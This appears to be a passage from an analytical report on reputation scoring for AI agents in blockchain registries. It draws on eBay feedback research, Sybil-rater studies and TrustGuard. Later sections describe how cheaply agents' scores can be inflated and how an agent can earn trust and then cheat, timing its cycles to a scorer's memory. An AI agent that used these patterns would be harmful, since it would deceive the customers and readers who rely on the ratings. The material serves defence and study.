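Even a small doubt about whether the ratings are informative can leave a large disagreement, as an example from Acemoglu and colleagues shows. With illustrative numbers, Reader 1 expects about 75% positive ratings for honest targets and 25% for manipulators, while Reader 2 expects 76% and 24%. Each is 99.9% sure that the true share is within a quarter of a percentage point of its own figure, and assigns the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that the ratings carry no information. Suppose that exactly 75% of the ratings are positive.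 Reader 1 becomes almost certain that the target is honest. Reader 2 finds that 75% matches neither of its figures, so it concludes that the ratings are uninformative and returns to its prior. If that prior was 1/3, Reader 1 ends with a probability of nearly 1 that the target is honest and Reader 2 with 1/3, although their expected shares differed by only one percentage point.

Before any ratings arrive, each reader is almost sure that it will learn the truth and that the other reader will not.

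The main theorem shows that something like this can happen near every standard model, including those in which both readers expect the same shares. However small the uncertainty, it can be spread in a way that makes both readers almost certain that they will end up disagreeing substantially. If their priors also differ, they end up disagreeing for every long-run share of positives that could occur. The theorem doesn't imply that every small uncertainty has this effect, and the sharp-edged ranges in the example are rather contrived.

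For smoother kinds of uncertainty, Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement is robust if the share that one reader expects from honest targets would also convince the other reader that the target is honest, and if the same is true for manipulators. Otherwise, agreement is fragile. In a simple version, where each reader's expected share is off by a random error, robustness depends on how quickly large errors become improbable. Agreement is robust if the errors have thin tails, as in the normal distribution, but not if they have fat tails, as in the Pareto distribution.

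Suppose Reader 1 expects 90% positives from honest targets and 10% from manipulators, while Reader 2 expects 60% and 40%. The target's actual share is 90%. Reader 2's estimate was therefore off by 30 points if the target is honest and by 50 points if it is a manipulator. With thin tails and very little uncertainty, a 50-point error is so much less likely than a 30-point one that Reader 2 accepts that the target is honest. With fat tails in which the likelihood of an error falls with the square of its size, the smaller error is only (50/30)², or about 2.8, times as likely as the larger one. If both readers start from even odds, Reader 2's probability that the target is honest levels off at 0.74, while Reader 1's approaches 1.

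In this smoother version, the readers stay far apart only if their expectations were far apart to begin with, which makes the disagreement less worrying. Under the same formula, if Reader 2 had expected 80% and 20%, its errors would be 10 and 70 points, and it would end at 0.98.

Fat tails arise naturally when a reader doesn't know how reliable its own estimate is. That seems true of anyone scoring a new registry, because nobody has had time to learn what a manipulator's ratings usually look like.

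*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, shows that two readers eventually agree if both are certain that honest targets get mostly positive ratings and manipulators get mostly negative ones, even if they are unsure of the exact shares. They may keep disagreeing if either thinks that praise might count against a target. The 2016 paper defends that suspicion with the example of a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few articles there help a candidate for promotion, but two thousand would make the president doubt the description of the journal.

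All of this concerns the very long run. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that if the uncertainty is small enough and the standard model predicts agreement, the readers' beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before separating. In a calculation where the readers knew the shares to about three decimal places, their expected disagreement shrank at first and began to grow quickly only after about 30 observations. Many targets will never accumulate that many. At least nine in ten of the agents in Liu's registry data had no ratings at all, so for them the choice of prior matters far more than the theorem does.

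### Targets that divide opinion

In the cases so far, readers disagreed about the target's honesty, so at least one of them was wrong. Readers can also disagree when there is no such fact to be wrong about. For example, a blunt code reviewer may suit one client and exasperate another, and both clients can rate it accurately.

Massa and Avesani (2005) made this argument about Epinions, a product-review site whose members could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. Many members trusted certain users whom many others distrusted. Massa and Avesani concluded that no global score could be right for such users, and that their scores have to depend on who is asking.

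Victor, Cornelis and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Analysis of Trust-Enhanced Recommenders for Controversial Items*, looked at the same question for products on the site. The 49,290 users in their data had rated 139,738 products and made 487,003 statements of trust in one another.

Victor and colleagues first needed a way to identify products that divide opinion. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, can mislead. Suppose one product gets one 1-star rating, one 2-star rating, three 4-star ratings and five 5-star ratings, while another gets 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 ratings at one to five stars respectively. The first has the larger standard deviation, 1.34 against 1.15, although most of its raters liked it. The researchers therefore also measured the share of ratings that fall outside the two neighbouring star levels with the most ratings combined, which is 0.20 for the first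 product and 0.44 for the second. They called a product controversial if it scored high on both measures and had at least 20 ratings, and 266 products qualified.

They then hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it. The simplest personal method averaged the ratings of people the user trusted. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.33 stars for controversial products and 0.87 for a random selection of popular ones. A standard method that relies on people with similar tastes was about as accurate, with errors of 1.34 and 0.84. It could make predictions for 81% of the hidden ratings of controversial products, while the trust-based average could do so for 41%. Adding ratings from people trusted by the user's trusted contacts raised that 41% to 76%, but the average error rose slightly, to 1.37.

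So these experiments give only weak support for asking one's friends. An error of 1.3 on a five-star scale is large, and knowing whom a user trusted barely reduced it, so personal scoring leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained. The experiments don't show that a global score would have done as well, because both methods are personal and the comparison includes no plain average.

### Measuring divergence and finding its source

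One way to measure how much two scorers disagree is to compare their rankings of the targets using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of target pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Another measure is the share of targets on which their verdicts differ at a given threshold.

The two measures can give very different impressions. In this invented example both scorers have a threshold of 90.

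| Target | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | both accept |
| B | 91 | 88 | differ |
| C | 89 | 92 | differ |
| D | 70 | 65 | both refuse |
| E | 40 | 45 | both refuse |

The scorers reach different verdicts on two of the five targets, even though they order nine of the ten pairs the same way, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8.

The share of differing verdicts can also mislead, because scorers can agree by chance. If two scorers each accepted 95% of targets at random, they would reach the same verdict about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it works for any number of scorers.

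In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) developed a way to find out why scorers disagree, using six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. For 924 companies rated by all six, the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues think this is partly because credit ratings have a clear object, the probability of default, while people disagree about what good environmental or social performance is.

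They divided the disagreement into three sources. *Scope* is the set of attributes that an agency considers, so two agencies differ in scope if only one looks at lobbying. *Measurement* is how an agency puts a number on an attribute. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. *Weight* is how much each attribute contributes to the final rating.

Berg and colleagues separated the three by sorting the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaging each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings from its category scores. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, so getting the agencies to agree on weights would do little to reduce it. Some of the measurement differences are hard to excuse. Whether a company's chief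 executive also chairs its board is public record, yet the agencies' scores for this had a correlation of only 0.59.

The same three sources of disagreement apply to scorers that read a record of AI agents. Scope is which tags a scorer accepts, measurement is how it turns the entries under one tag into a number, and weight is how it combines the tags. The percentages probably don't carry over, because the agencies gather much of their evidence separately, whereas these scorers start from the same entries. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency with a good overall view of a company tended to score it well in every category. A fixed formula that scores each tag separately wouldn't do this, though a language model that reads the whole record might.

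One advantage of published formulas is that anyone can change one part at a time and see how the score changes. Suppose a target's quality ratings have a mean of 78 and a median of 95, and it scores 90 for reliability and 40 for cost. Scorer 1 uses the mean, ignores cost, and weights quality and reliability equally, which gives a score of 84. Scorer 2 uses the median and weights quality at 0.6 and reliability and cost at 0.2 each, which gives a score of 83.

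| Change made to Scorer 1 | Source | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the median for quality | Measurement | 92.5 | +8.5 |
| Include cost, with equal weights | Scope | 75 | −17.5 |
| Adopt Scorer 2's weights | Weight | 83 | +8 |

The scorers are one point apart only because three much larger differences happen to cancel, and they wouldn't cancel for a target that was both cheap and good. Berg and colleagues saw some of the same cancelling, with agencies agreeing more about a company's overall environmental record than about its water or energy use. How the gap divides among the three differences also depends on the order of the changes. If cost comes in first, scope accounts for −14.7 points and measurement for +5.7. A fair comparison would average the results over every order and use many targets rather than one.

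## How reliable are public feedback records?

Two scorers that agree may both be wrong because the record they rely on has gaps. The most thorough evidence about such gaps comes from eBay, where researchers have compared the ratings with the sales behind them. The new registries of AI agents have different and more serious gaps.

### eBay's missing complaints

In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) examined 36,233 eBay sales from early 1999, when buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Buyers left a rating after 51.7% of the sales. Of those ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.3% were neutral and 0.6% were negative.

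Buyers and sellers tended to match each other's ratings. When both left a rating and the buyer's was positive, the seller's nearly always was too. When the buyer's was neutral or negative, the seller's was positive only 39% of the time. A buyer who complained in public therefore risked a bad rating in return. Sellers who praised the buyer first received a neutral or negative rating in 0.07% of cases, compared with 0.81% for satisfied sellers who waited or left no rating. Resnick and Zeckhauser don't treat these figures as proof of retaliation or politeness. A parcel lost in the post can annoy both sides, and a seller who rates promptly may also answer questions well.

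Complaints were rare but informative. Resnick and Zeckhauser fitted a formula for the probability *p* that the next buyer would report a problem:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.94 + 0.77 ln(b + 1) − 0.51 ln(g + 1)

Here *g* is the number of positive ratings the seller already has, and *b* is the number of neutral and negative ones. The table compares the formula's predictions with three simpler scores. One is the net score eBay displayed at the time, which was the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

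| Seller's past ratings | Net score | Share positive | Beta mean | Predicted chance of a reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 0.50 | 1.91% |
| 1 positive | 1 | 100% | 0.67 | 1.34% |
| 100 positive | 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.18% |
| 100 positive, 3 negative | 97 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.53% |

The net score is almost the same for the last two sellers, although one is nearly three times as likely to cause a problem. The share of positive ratings wrongly ranks the seller with a single sale above the veteran with three complaints. The Beta mean ranks them correctly, but it is far too low for newcomers if read as a probability. Its two imaginary ratings imply that half of newcomers' sales will go badly, but buyers reported problems with about one in fifty.

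The formula explains only a small part of the variation in which sales go wrong. Even so, a buyer could have used it to avoid 81.5% of the sales that led to a complaint, while also turning down half of the trouble-free ones.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested how much more buyers would pay a seller with a good record. A postcard dealer with a net feedback score above 2,000 sold 198 matched pairs of lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new names with no history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the size of the premium is very uncertain. Part of it may also have come from past customers, who knew the dealer and didn't need the record.

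In a second experiment, the researchers planted one or two negative ratings on some of the new names, compared sales of another 35 pairs, and found no measurable effect. The sample was small, but they suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which had barely moved. They also cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003, so most buyers seem to have used whichever score eBay showed them.

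### What silence can reveal

Nearly half of the buyers in the 1999 data left no rating. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) developed a way to estimate the opinions of traders who left none, and applied it to 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers had rated 68% of those sales, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

The method assumes that traders either report honestly or stay silent, and it uses one partner's rating to help interpret the other's silence. In these data, sellers left no rating after 16% of the sales that buyers rated positive, but after 44% of those that buyers rated neutral or negative. Sellers are more likely to be unhappy when buyers are unhappy, so the difference suggests that unhappy sellers are more often silent. The same comparison works for buyers. In the simplest version, each trader is satisfied, mildly dissatisfied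 or very dissatisfied, and leaves one of three ratings or none. That gives 16 combinations to count and 15 unknown quantities to estimate.

A fuller version, which also uses the order and timing of the ratings, estimates that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. If the seller had not yet left a rating, a satisfied buyer had a 68% chance of leaving one and a very dissatisfied buyer had a 79% chance, although the second figure is imprecise. A mildly dissatisfied buyer had less than a 3% chance, so the dissatisfaction missing from eBay's record was mostly mild.

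Praise from the seller widened the gap, more than tripling the rate at which satisfied buyers left ratings and cutting the rate among mildly dissatisfied buyers by almost two thirds. Very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain, perhaps because a seller who had already left a rating could no longer retaliate.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the ratings are honest. They imply about 10,400 mildly dissatisfied buyers, but buyers in the data left only 163 neutral ratings. If some disappointed buyers left a positive rating out of politeness, satisfaction was probably even lower than estimated.

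Dellarocas and Wood argued that eBay should publish how many of each trader's sales drew no rating. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) showed how useful that number could be. They divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, instead of only the rated ones, and found that the result was more informative than the percentage eBay displayed. Buyers who had dealt with sellers that scored well on this measure were more likely to buy on eBay again.

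Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales without a complaint, and one has 80 positive ratings while the other has 50. The usual percentage gives both 100, while the measure that counts silent sales gives 80 and 50. Across the coin auctions, counting silent sales lowers the proportion of positive outcomes from 99% to 67%. That underestimates how many buyers were satisfied, because it treats every silent buyer as a failure, and on Dellarocas and Wood's figures more than a third of them were satisfied. The measure is better suited to comparing sellers, but it could still be unfair to one whose customers rarely rate anyone. That could easily happen to an agent whose customers are programs that nobody has set up to leave ratings.

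Public readers of eBay's record could not have made this calculation, because eBay did not show them the sales that received no feedback, and no formula could have made up for the missing data.

Biased ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones when there are enough of them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) found in *Learning from Online Ratings* that eBay ratings identified a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. If every seller's dissatisfied customers stay silent at about the same rate, the bias raises all the scores but barely changes their order.

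### How eBay changed its record

eBay later removed one of the reasons for staying silent. From May 2008, sellers could no longer leave negative ratings for buyers. Riley (2008), in *Is Ebay right to ban negative feedback?*, reported eBay's explanation that much of the negative feedback from sellers was retaliation against buyers who had complained honestly. Saeedi observed an improvement in the overall quality of the marketplace and attributes it to the change.

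Effects of this kind are hard to measure from the ratings that eBay changed. A rise in complaints after May 2008 could have meant that sellers were behaving worse or that buyers were less afraid to complain. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) therefore measured the effect with a second set of ratings, which eBay had not changed. eBay published these detailed ratings only as moving averages, so a seller couldn't tell which buyer had given a low one.

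In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) tested several ways of changing how feedback reaches traders. In their laboratory experiments, such changes could make reputation information more accurate, increase trust and make trade more efficient.

Agent registries cannot easily make ratings anonymous by averaging them, as eBay does, because every entry permanently shows the rater's address. An agent that receives a bad rating can see which account left it and retaliate by rating that account's agents badly. There is little sign of this so far, but agents have also rarely rated each other.

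### Ratings without evidence of a dealing

Since February 2000, eBay has accepted ratings only from the buyer and seller in a completed sale, but ERC-8004 lets almost anyone rate an agent. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 feedback entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, about 155,000 in all. The table gives their main results. A *Sybil identity* is one of several identities that the same party secretly runs.

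| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Entries without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Unrevoked entries from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
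| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some entries are hard to compare even when they carry the same tag. The 19 ratings on Ethereum tagged "review" have a median of 4, but about a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some raters evidently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Under the standard, "reachable" is meant to be a yes or no, recorded as 1 or 0, but some entries with that tag are as high as 65. All 2,946 entries tagged "trade" on Base are 0.

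Base also has 20 values below zero and 764 above 100. Raters deliberately used 730 of the values above 100 to record revenue, and these distort any average that includes them. A reader can remove them by filtering on tags, but filtering can't separate 4 out of 5 from 4 out of 100 when both are tagged "review".

Xiong and colleagues searched the files that raters can attach to their entries for evidence of real dealings. Almost none contained a payment reference or identified a task. Because raters might have paid without saying so, the researchers also checked payment histories on Base. Between 3 February and 13 May 2026, only 6.2% of raters there had sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer used by x402, a payment system for software agents. Raters could still have used a free service or paid in some other way, so the missing evidence doesn't show that the ratings are false, but readers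 have almost no way to confirm them.

### The price of a better score

The low cost of manipulation follows from how averages work. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, which is below 90, and a scorer ignores any value above 100. Raising the mean to 90 takes

k = n(90 − m) / 10

extra ratings of 100, rounded up to a whole number. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more, and one with 400 such ratings needs 400 more. Most agents have so few ratings that the number is tiny. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed just one extra rating on each blockchain, and that between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The only charge for writing an entry is the network fee, which explains the prices in the table.

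The possible gains are also small, but much larger than the cost. The researchers could link some x402 payments on Base to individual agents, and those agents had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of the manipulation.

A scorer that accepts values outside the range from 0 to 100 is even easier to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. The same entry would hardly affect the median, because an attacker needs to control about half of the entries to move the median arbitrarily far.

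More elaborate scoring formulas can also be cheap to fool. The translation agent with four perfect ratings from one customer scored 82 under Quicknode's formula. Four more perfect ratings from four new addresses would raise its score to 91. The fees would be about one cent on Base or 22 cents on Ethereum, and setting up the addresses would cost extra. The new ratings would also take the agent past the five interactions that Quicknode advises readers to look for.

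Xiong and colleagues calculated their prices for a plain average over all raters, which is the least cautious way to read the registry. A reader that counts only raters it already trusts would ignore all four new ratings, but it may find that none of its trusted raters has ever dealt with the target.

### Who is writing the ratings?

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where raters got their first money. A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay fees, so another account has to send it some. The researchers followed these first payments back from account to account and grouped raters whose payments led to the same origin. They also connected groups across the three blockchains when the same address had funded them. They did not count programs that fund accounts automatically as a shared origin.

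Removing the entries from flagged raters left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no feedback. Among agents that kept at least one entry, the flagged entries had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered them by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Self-promotion could explain the increase on Ethereum but not the decreases on the other two chains.

Shared funding is only an indirect sign that one party controls several accounts. If a platform sends each new user a little currency for fees, its users may all have the same first funder, and the test could flag them even if they are honest and unconnected. Platforms already create agent identities in bulk. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Those identities were for agents rather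 than raters, but a platform could easily fund its users' accounts in the same way. The test can also miss a manipulator who funds each account from a different source.

The largest groups behaved in ways that suggest coordination, moving through long lists of agents and repeatedly leaving the same scores and tags. Software probably wrote these entries, but they weren't necessarily dishonest. A monitoring service that tests thousands of agents and reports the results accurately could produce a similar pattern. The flagged percentages are therefore better read as the share of raters that need investigation than as the share that are fraudulent.

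The record also looks thin by simple counts, which don't depend on the funding test. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of its registered agents had no raters. Agents rarely rated one another, and most feedback came from ordinary accounts. In the discussion, readers pointed out that much of what agents do is never recorded on a blockchain, and OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably made activity look lower than it was.

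The commercial tracker ASPERN reported on 1 December 2026 that it had read 911,582 ratings of agents. Ten addresses accounted for 34% of them. Of the 236,802 agents with any ratings, 217,859 (92%) had only one rater. ASPERN may not cover the same blockchains as Xiong and colleagues, so the difference between their totals is not a reliable measure of growth.

When a target has only one rater, many of the differences between scoring methods stop mattering because there are no other raters to weigh that one against. EigenTrust gives the target some trust only if trust reaches that rater's address. The reader's verdict then depends mostly on what it believes about that rater. A reader's opinion of ten addresses likewise determines how it judges about a third of all the ratings.

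### Which disagreements come from the record?

To find the source of a disagreement, it helps to ask whether the scorers would still disagree if the record contained every relevant fact. For example, the share of positive ratings gives a different answer from Resnick and Zeckhauser's formula on whether an eBay seller with 100 positive ratings and three negative ones is safer than one with a single positive rating. Both methods use the full list of ratings, so the disagreement comes from the scorers. Researchers can settle it by checking which sellers' later sales lead to complaints. The large gap between the mean and the median after one absurd entry also comes from the scorers.

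Other disagreements arise because the record omits a fact that each reader then has to guess. A "review" of 4 counts as 80% to a reader that assumes a five-point scale and 4% to one that assumes a hundred-point scale. The translation agent with four extra ratings scores 91 under Quicknode's formula if its five raters are separate customers, but 79 if they are all the same party and the reader counts them as one rater. A better formula might improve the guesses, but it couldn't recover a scale missing from the record.

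To fix these problems, Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry set a unit and range for each tag and require each entry to refer to a payment or task that readers can verify. The first change would settle the disagreement about the 4. The second would make it harder to invent a customer, though one party could still make five real payments.

Gaps in a feedback record can also make agents agree when they shouldn't. On eBay, mildly disappointed buyers rarely left ratings, so nearly all sellers looked excellent under any formula that used only the published ratings. Agents who compared the scores they had calculated would have found little disagreement and no sign that about a fifth of buyers were unhappy.

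On eBay, ratings are tied to real sales and many sellers have dozens of ratings, so readers can reduce much of their disagreement by testing their scorers against later complaints. This won't help much in the agent registries yet, because most rated agents have only one rater, and readers usually have no evidence that the rater ever used the agent.

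## How can an agent earn trust slowly and then abuse it?

A target can behave well until readers trust it and then abuse that trust, all at once or in small doses. This is *slow-burn manipulation*, and it can work even if the record is complete and every rating in it is accurate and genuine, because the record covers only past behavior.

### Four patterns of abuse

The simplest way is to behave honestly for a long time and then start cheating. Suppose a target has 200 successes with 200 different customers and then cheats everyone it deals with. Any scorer that averages over the target's whole history will react slowly, and EigenTrust may barely react at all, because it treats a cheated customer's complaint the same as no report. If the target cheats only new customers, the 200 old ones keep vouching for it, and its EigenTrust score hardly falls however many people it cheats.

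A target can also alternate between good and bad conduct. Salehi-Abari and White's *DART* describes a "con-man" attack, in which an agent is honest in several dealings, cheats when the stakes are high, regains its victim's trust and cheats again. If the target spreads out its bad deals, it may never be refused, because a trust threshold of 0.8 has to tolerate some failures. After 200 successes, it can cheat in every fifth deal forever and keep a Beta mean above 0.8. A scorer that reduces the weight of past deals by 5% at each new deal is stricter, but the target can still cheat in every seventh deal and stay above the threshold.

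In the third pattern, the target is honest in small deals and cheats in large ones. After 99 honest one-dollar deals, it has a Beta mean of 0.99. If it then steals 1,000 dollars, a scorer that counts deals lowers this to 0.98, while one that weights them by value lowers it to 0.09. Both scorers gave 0.99 before the theft, so weighting by value protects only later customers. If an honest deal earns the target one dollar, and it values each future deal 5% less than the one before, all its future honest deals are worth 0.95/0.05, or 19 dollars. It therefore profits from any theft worth more than that, even if it loses all future deals. Readers can protect themselves by limiting how much they risk, but most entries in the agent registries give no evidence of a payment, so readers often can't tell how large the earlier deals were.

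Finally, a target can behave well towards only some readers. If it serves 90 established customers properly and cheats 10 newcomers, its Beta mean is 0.89. An established customer can safely rely on that score, but a newcomer who does so will be cheated. Personal scorers help a newcomer that knows other newcomers, but they mislead one that knows only established customers, because those customers all truthfully recommend the target. EigenTrust has a similar weakness, since a target can behave well mainly towards the seed set and the agents that the seeds trust.

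### What forgetting gains and loses

The usual remedy for an agent that suddenly starts abusing trust is to give older evidence less weight, which is called forgetting. Without forgetting, the Beta mean after 200 successes and *s* failures is 201/(202 + *s*), which first drops below 0.8 at the fiftieth failure.

If the scorer keeps 95% of past weight at each deal, the total weight of the evidence settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. A target with a long unbroken run of successes therefore has a score of 21/22, or 0.95. After *k* failures in a row the score is

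(20 × 0.95ᵏ + 1) / 22

which is 0.82 after three failures and 0.79 after four. The reader refuses the target after 4 failures instead of 50.

The same forgetting also makes it easier for the target to regain trust. Suppose it fails 200 times after its 200 successes, then behaves perfectly. The table shows when each scorer would refuse the target and later accept it again. The last row is an invented variant that forgets successes quickly and failures slowly.

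| Scorer | Failures until refusal | Successes until readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successes | 51 | 600 |
| Beta mean, no forgetting | 50 | 603 |
| Beta mean, keeps 95% of past weight | 4 | 35 |
| Beta mean, keeps 95% for successes and 99% for failures | 4 | 300 |

Two readers with different memories therefore disagree twice. The reader that forgets old evidence starts refusing the target at the fourth failure, while the other accepts it until the fiftieth. Once the target behaves well again, the forgetting reader accepts it after 35 successes and the other only after 603. Which reader is right during the recovery depends on whether the target has really changed, and 35 good deals are weak evidence of that if it has turned bad before.

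The long recoveries in the table apply only to a target that keeps failing long after it has been detected. A target that stops failing as soon as it is refused needs only two successes to get back to 0.8 with forgetting, and three without. It can get those successes from readers with lower thresholds.

The last row seems to offer the best of both, and some theory supports remembering failures longer. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) model sellers whose quality changes at random times. After a bad rating, buyers' estimate of a seller climbs back towards the market average but never passes it. If the average seller isn't worth buying from, a permanent record shuts out a badly rated seller forever. Every good seller eventually has a bad spell, so trade eventually stops. They propose deleting bad ratings after a fairly long time and good ratings after a short one, which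 encourages buyers to try sellers with no record. They acknowledge that Elul and Gottardi reached the opposite conclusion for credit markets, where lenders should forget defaults and remember repayments. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's argument rests on the information each sale produces for later buyers, while models like Elul and Gottardi's concern how records affect effort.

Forgetting failures slowly also penalizes honest agents that make occasional mistakes. If an honest agent fails in 5% of its deals through ordinary error, its score averages about 0.91 with 95% retention for both kinds of rating. The rule in the last row retains failures longer than successes, so the agent's score stays around 0.77 and the reader would refuse to deal with it, even though it succeeds 19 times out of 20.

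### Why opportunists spend their reputations

Economists have studied when a self-interested agent would keep a good reputation and when it would use it up. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, consider a long-lived player (here, the target) that deals with a series of short-lived ones (the readers). The target is either committed to good conduct or an opportunist that does whatever benefits it most over time. Readers can't see what it did, only a noisy public signal such as a rating. A single rating can be misleading either way, but over many deals readers can learn from the ratings how the target usually behaves.

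A mathematical proof shows that an opportunist can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would be against its interest in a one-off deal. With probability 1, readers of the shared evidence eventually learn that it is an opportunist.

Cripps and colleagues sketch the reasoning for a simple case. If an opportunist always behaved exactly like a committed target, readers couldn't learn from its ratings which kind they faced. A bad rating would then do it no harm, so it would have no reason not to cheat. It must therefore cheat at least some of the time. That makes its ratings slightly worse than a committed target's, and over a long enough record readers can identify it from the difference.

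Under the Beta mean, the temptation to cheat grows as the target builds a good record, because each failure lowers its score by less. One failure lowers the score by 0.07 after 10 successes, by 0.005 after 200, and by 0.0005 after 2,000. Forgetting old evidence stops the penalty from shrinking toward zero. With 95% retention, a failure after a long clean run lowers the score by about 0.045, however long the run.

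The theorem depends on noise. If readers could see every action perfectly, a single act of cheating would expose the opportunist, and fear of exposure could keep it honest forever. The theorem also doesn't predict when the opportunist's reputation will fade. Earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine showed that a very patient opportunist can earn nearly as much on average as if it could bind itself to good conduct, so its reputation may stay valuable for a long time. We therefore can't conclude from the theorem that an agent with 200 good ratings is about to turn, but it does suggest that a long clean record is a poor substitute for continued checking.

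This theory assumes that readers remember everything. If they see only recent dealings, an opportunist can restore its reputation and exploit it again. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a market where each newcomer sees only the last few periods of the target's record. Readers who can still see the target's past cheating know it is an opportunist, yet they gradually trust it more, because the target profits more by waiting to cheat until its record looks clean. They deal with it safely and add to its good record, which harms later readers who can no longer see the cheating. This is a problem for any scorer that treats a successful deal as a sign of good character, because the customers who reported those successes may have known the target was an opportunist.

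Memory can also be short because inspecting the past is costly. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011), customers pay to inspect a firm's past. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last misdeed is further back than anyone will pay to look, and then exploits the customers who trust it most. If memory fades too fast, the target may never go through a period of good behavior. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* considers readers who sample past dealings at random and are less likely to sample older ones. When the fading is fast enough, the target does whatever benefits it most in each deal, because good conduct today has too little effect on how later readers treat it.

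### TrustGuard's defence

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a scorer for targets that alternate. It divides time into intervals and combines the target's latest conduct with its history and any sudden change:

score = αR + βH + γ(R − H)

R is the average rating in the current interval, and H is an average over a fixed number of earlier intervals. H can be a plain average or one that counts bad intervals more heavily. The weight γ is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves.

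One test by Srivatsa and colleagues used α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and γ = 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement, with a memory of five intervals. If H is a plain average, a target that has been perfect for five intervals scores 1. If every deal in the next interval fails, its score drops to 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and a reader with a threshold of 0.8 refuses it. After five wholly bad intervals, one perfect interval raises its score only to 0.25, and it needs five perfect intervals in all to pass 0.8 again. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making γ for declines larger than β, but in this test it was a quarter of β, so their scorer could react more sharply than it did here.

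The TrustGuard paper measured success by how far, on average, an attacker's good conduct exceeds the trust it receives. A large gap means the attacker does a lot of honest work for little trust. In simulations of a 1,024-member network, attackers switched between good and bad conduct every 10 time units. The gap was close to zero against a scorer without TrustGuard's defences. Against TrustGuard with memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals, the gaps were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02, so the largest gain came when the memory was longer than the attacker's cycle.

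An attacker who knows the length of a scorer's memory can match its cycle of good and bad behavior to it. Srivatsa and colleagues found this to be the attacker's best strategy among those they tried. Switching at random times took attackers 2.28 times as much effort as switching regularly, and changing gradually took 1.36 times as much. Matching the cycle is easy when the scorer's formula is published, because anyone can look up the settings.

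A longer memory takes more storage, so TrustGuard summarises older intervals in progressively larger blocks. Eight stored numbers then cover about 256 intervals. In another test, an attacker behaved badly for 100 time units. A scorer with a memory of 10 intervals stopped penalising the attacker after 10 more units, while the version with block summaries still penalised it. An attacker that waited about 256 intervals could still clear its record.

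Delays in updating the record also weaken the defence. TrustGuard requires both parties to exchange signed proof of a deal before they rate it, and a trusted third party settles disputes. If that party is offline for 30% of the period the system remembers, the effort an attack requires falls by about a third, because the attacker can cheat repeatedly before any complaint counts.

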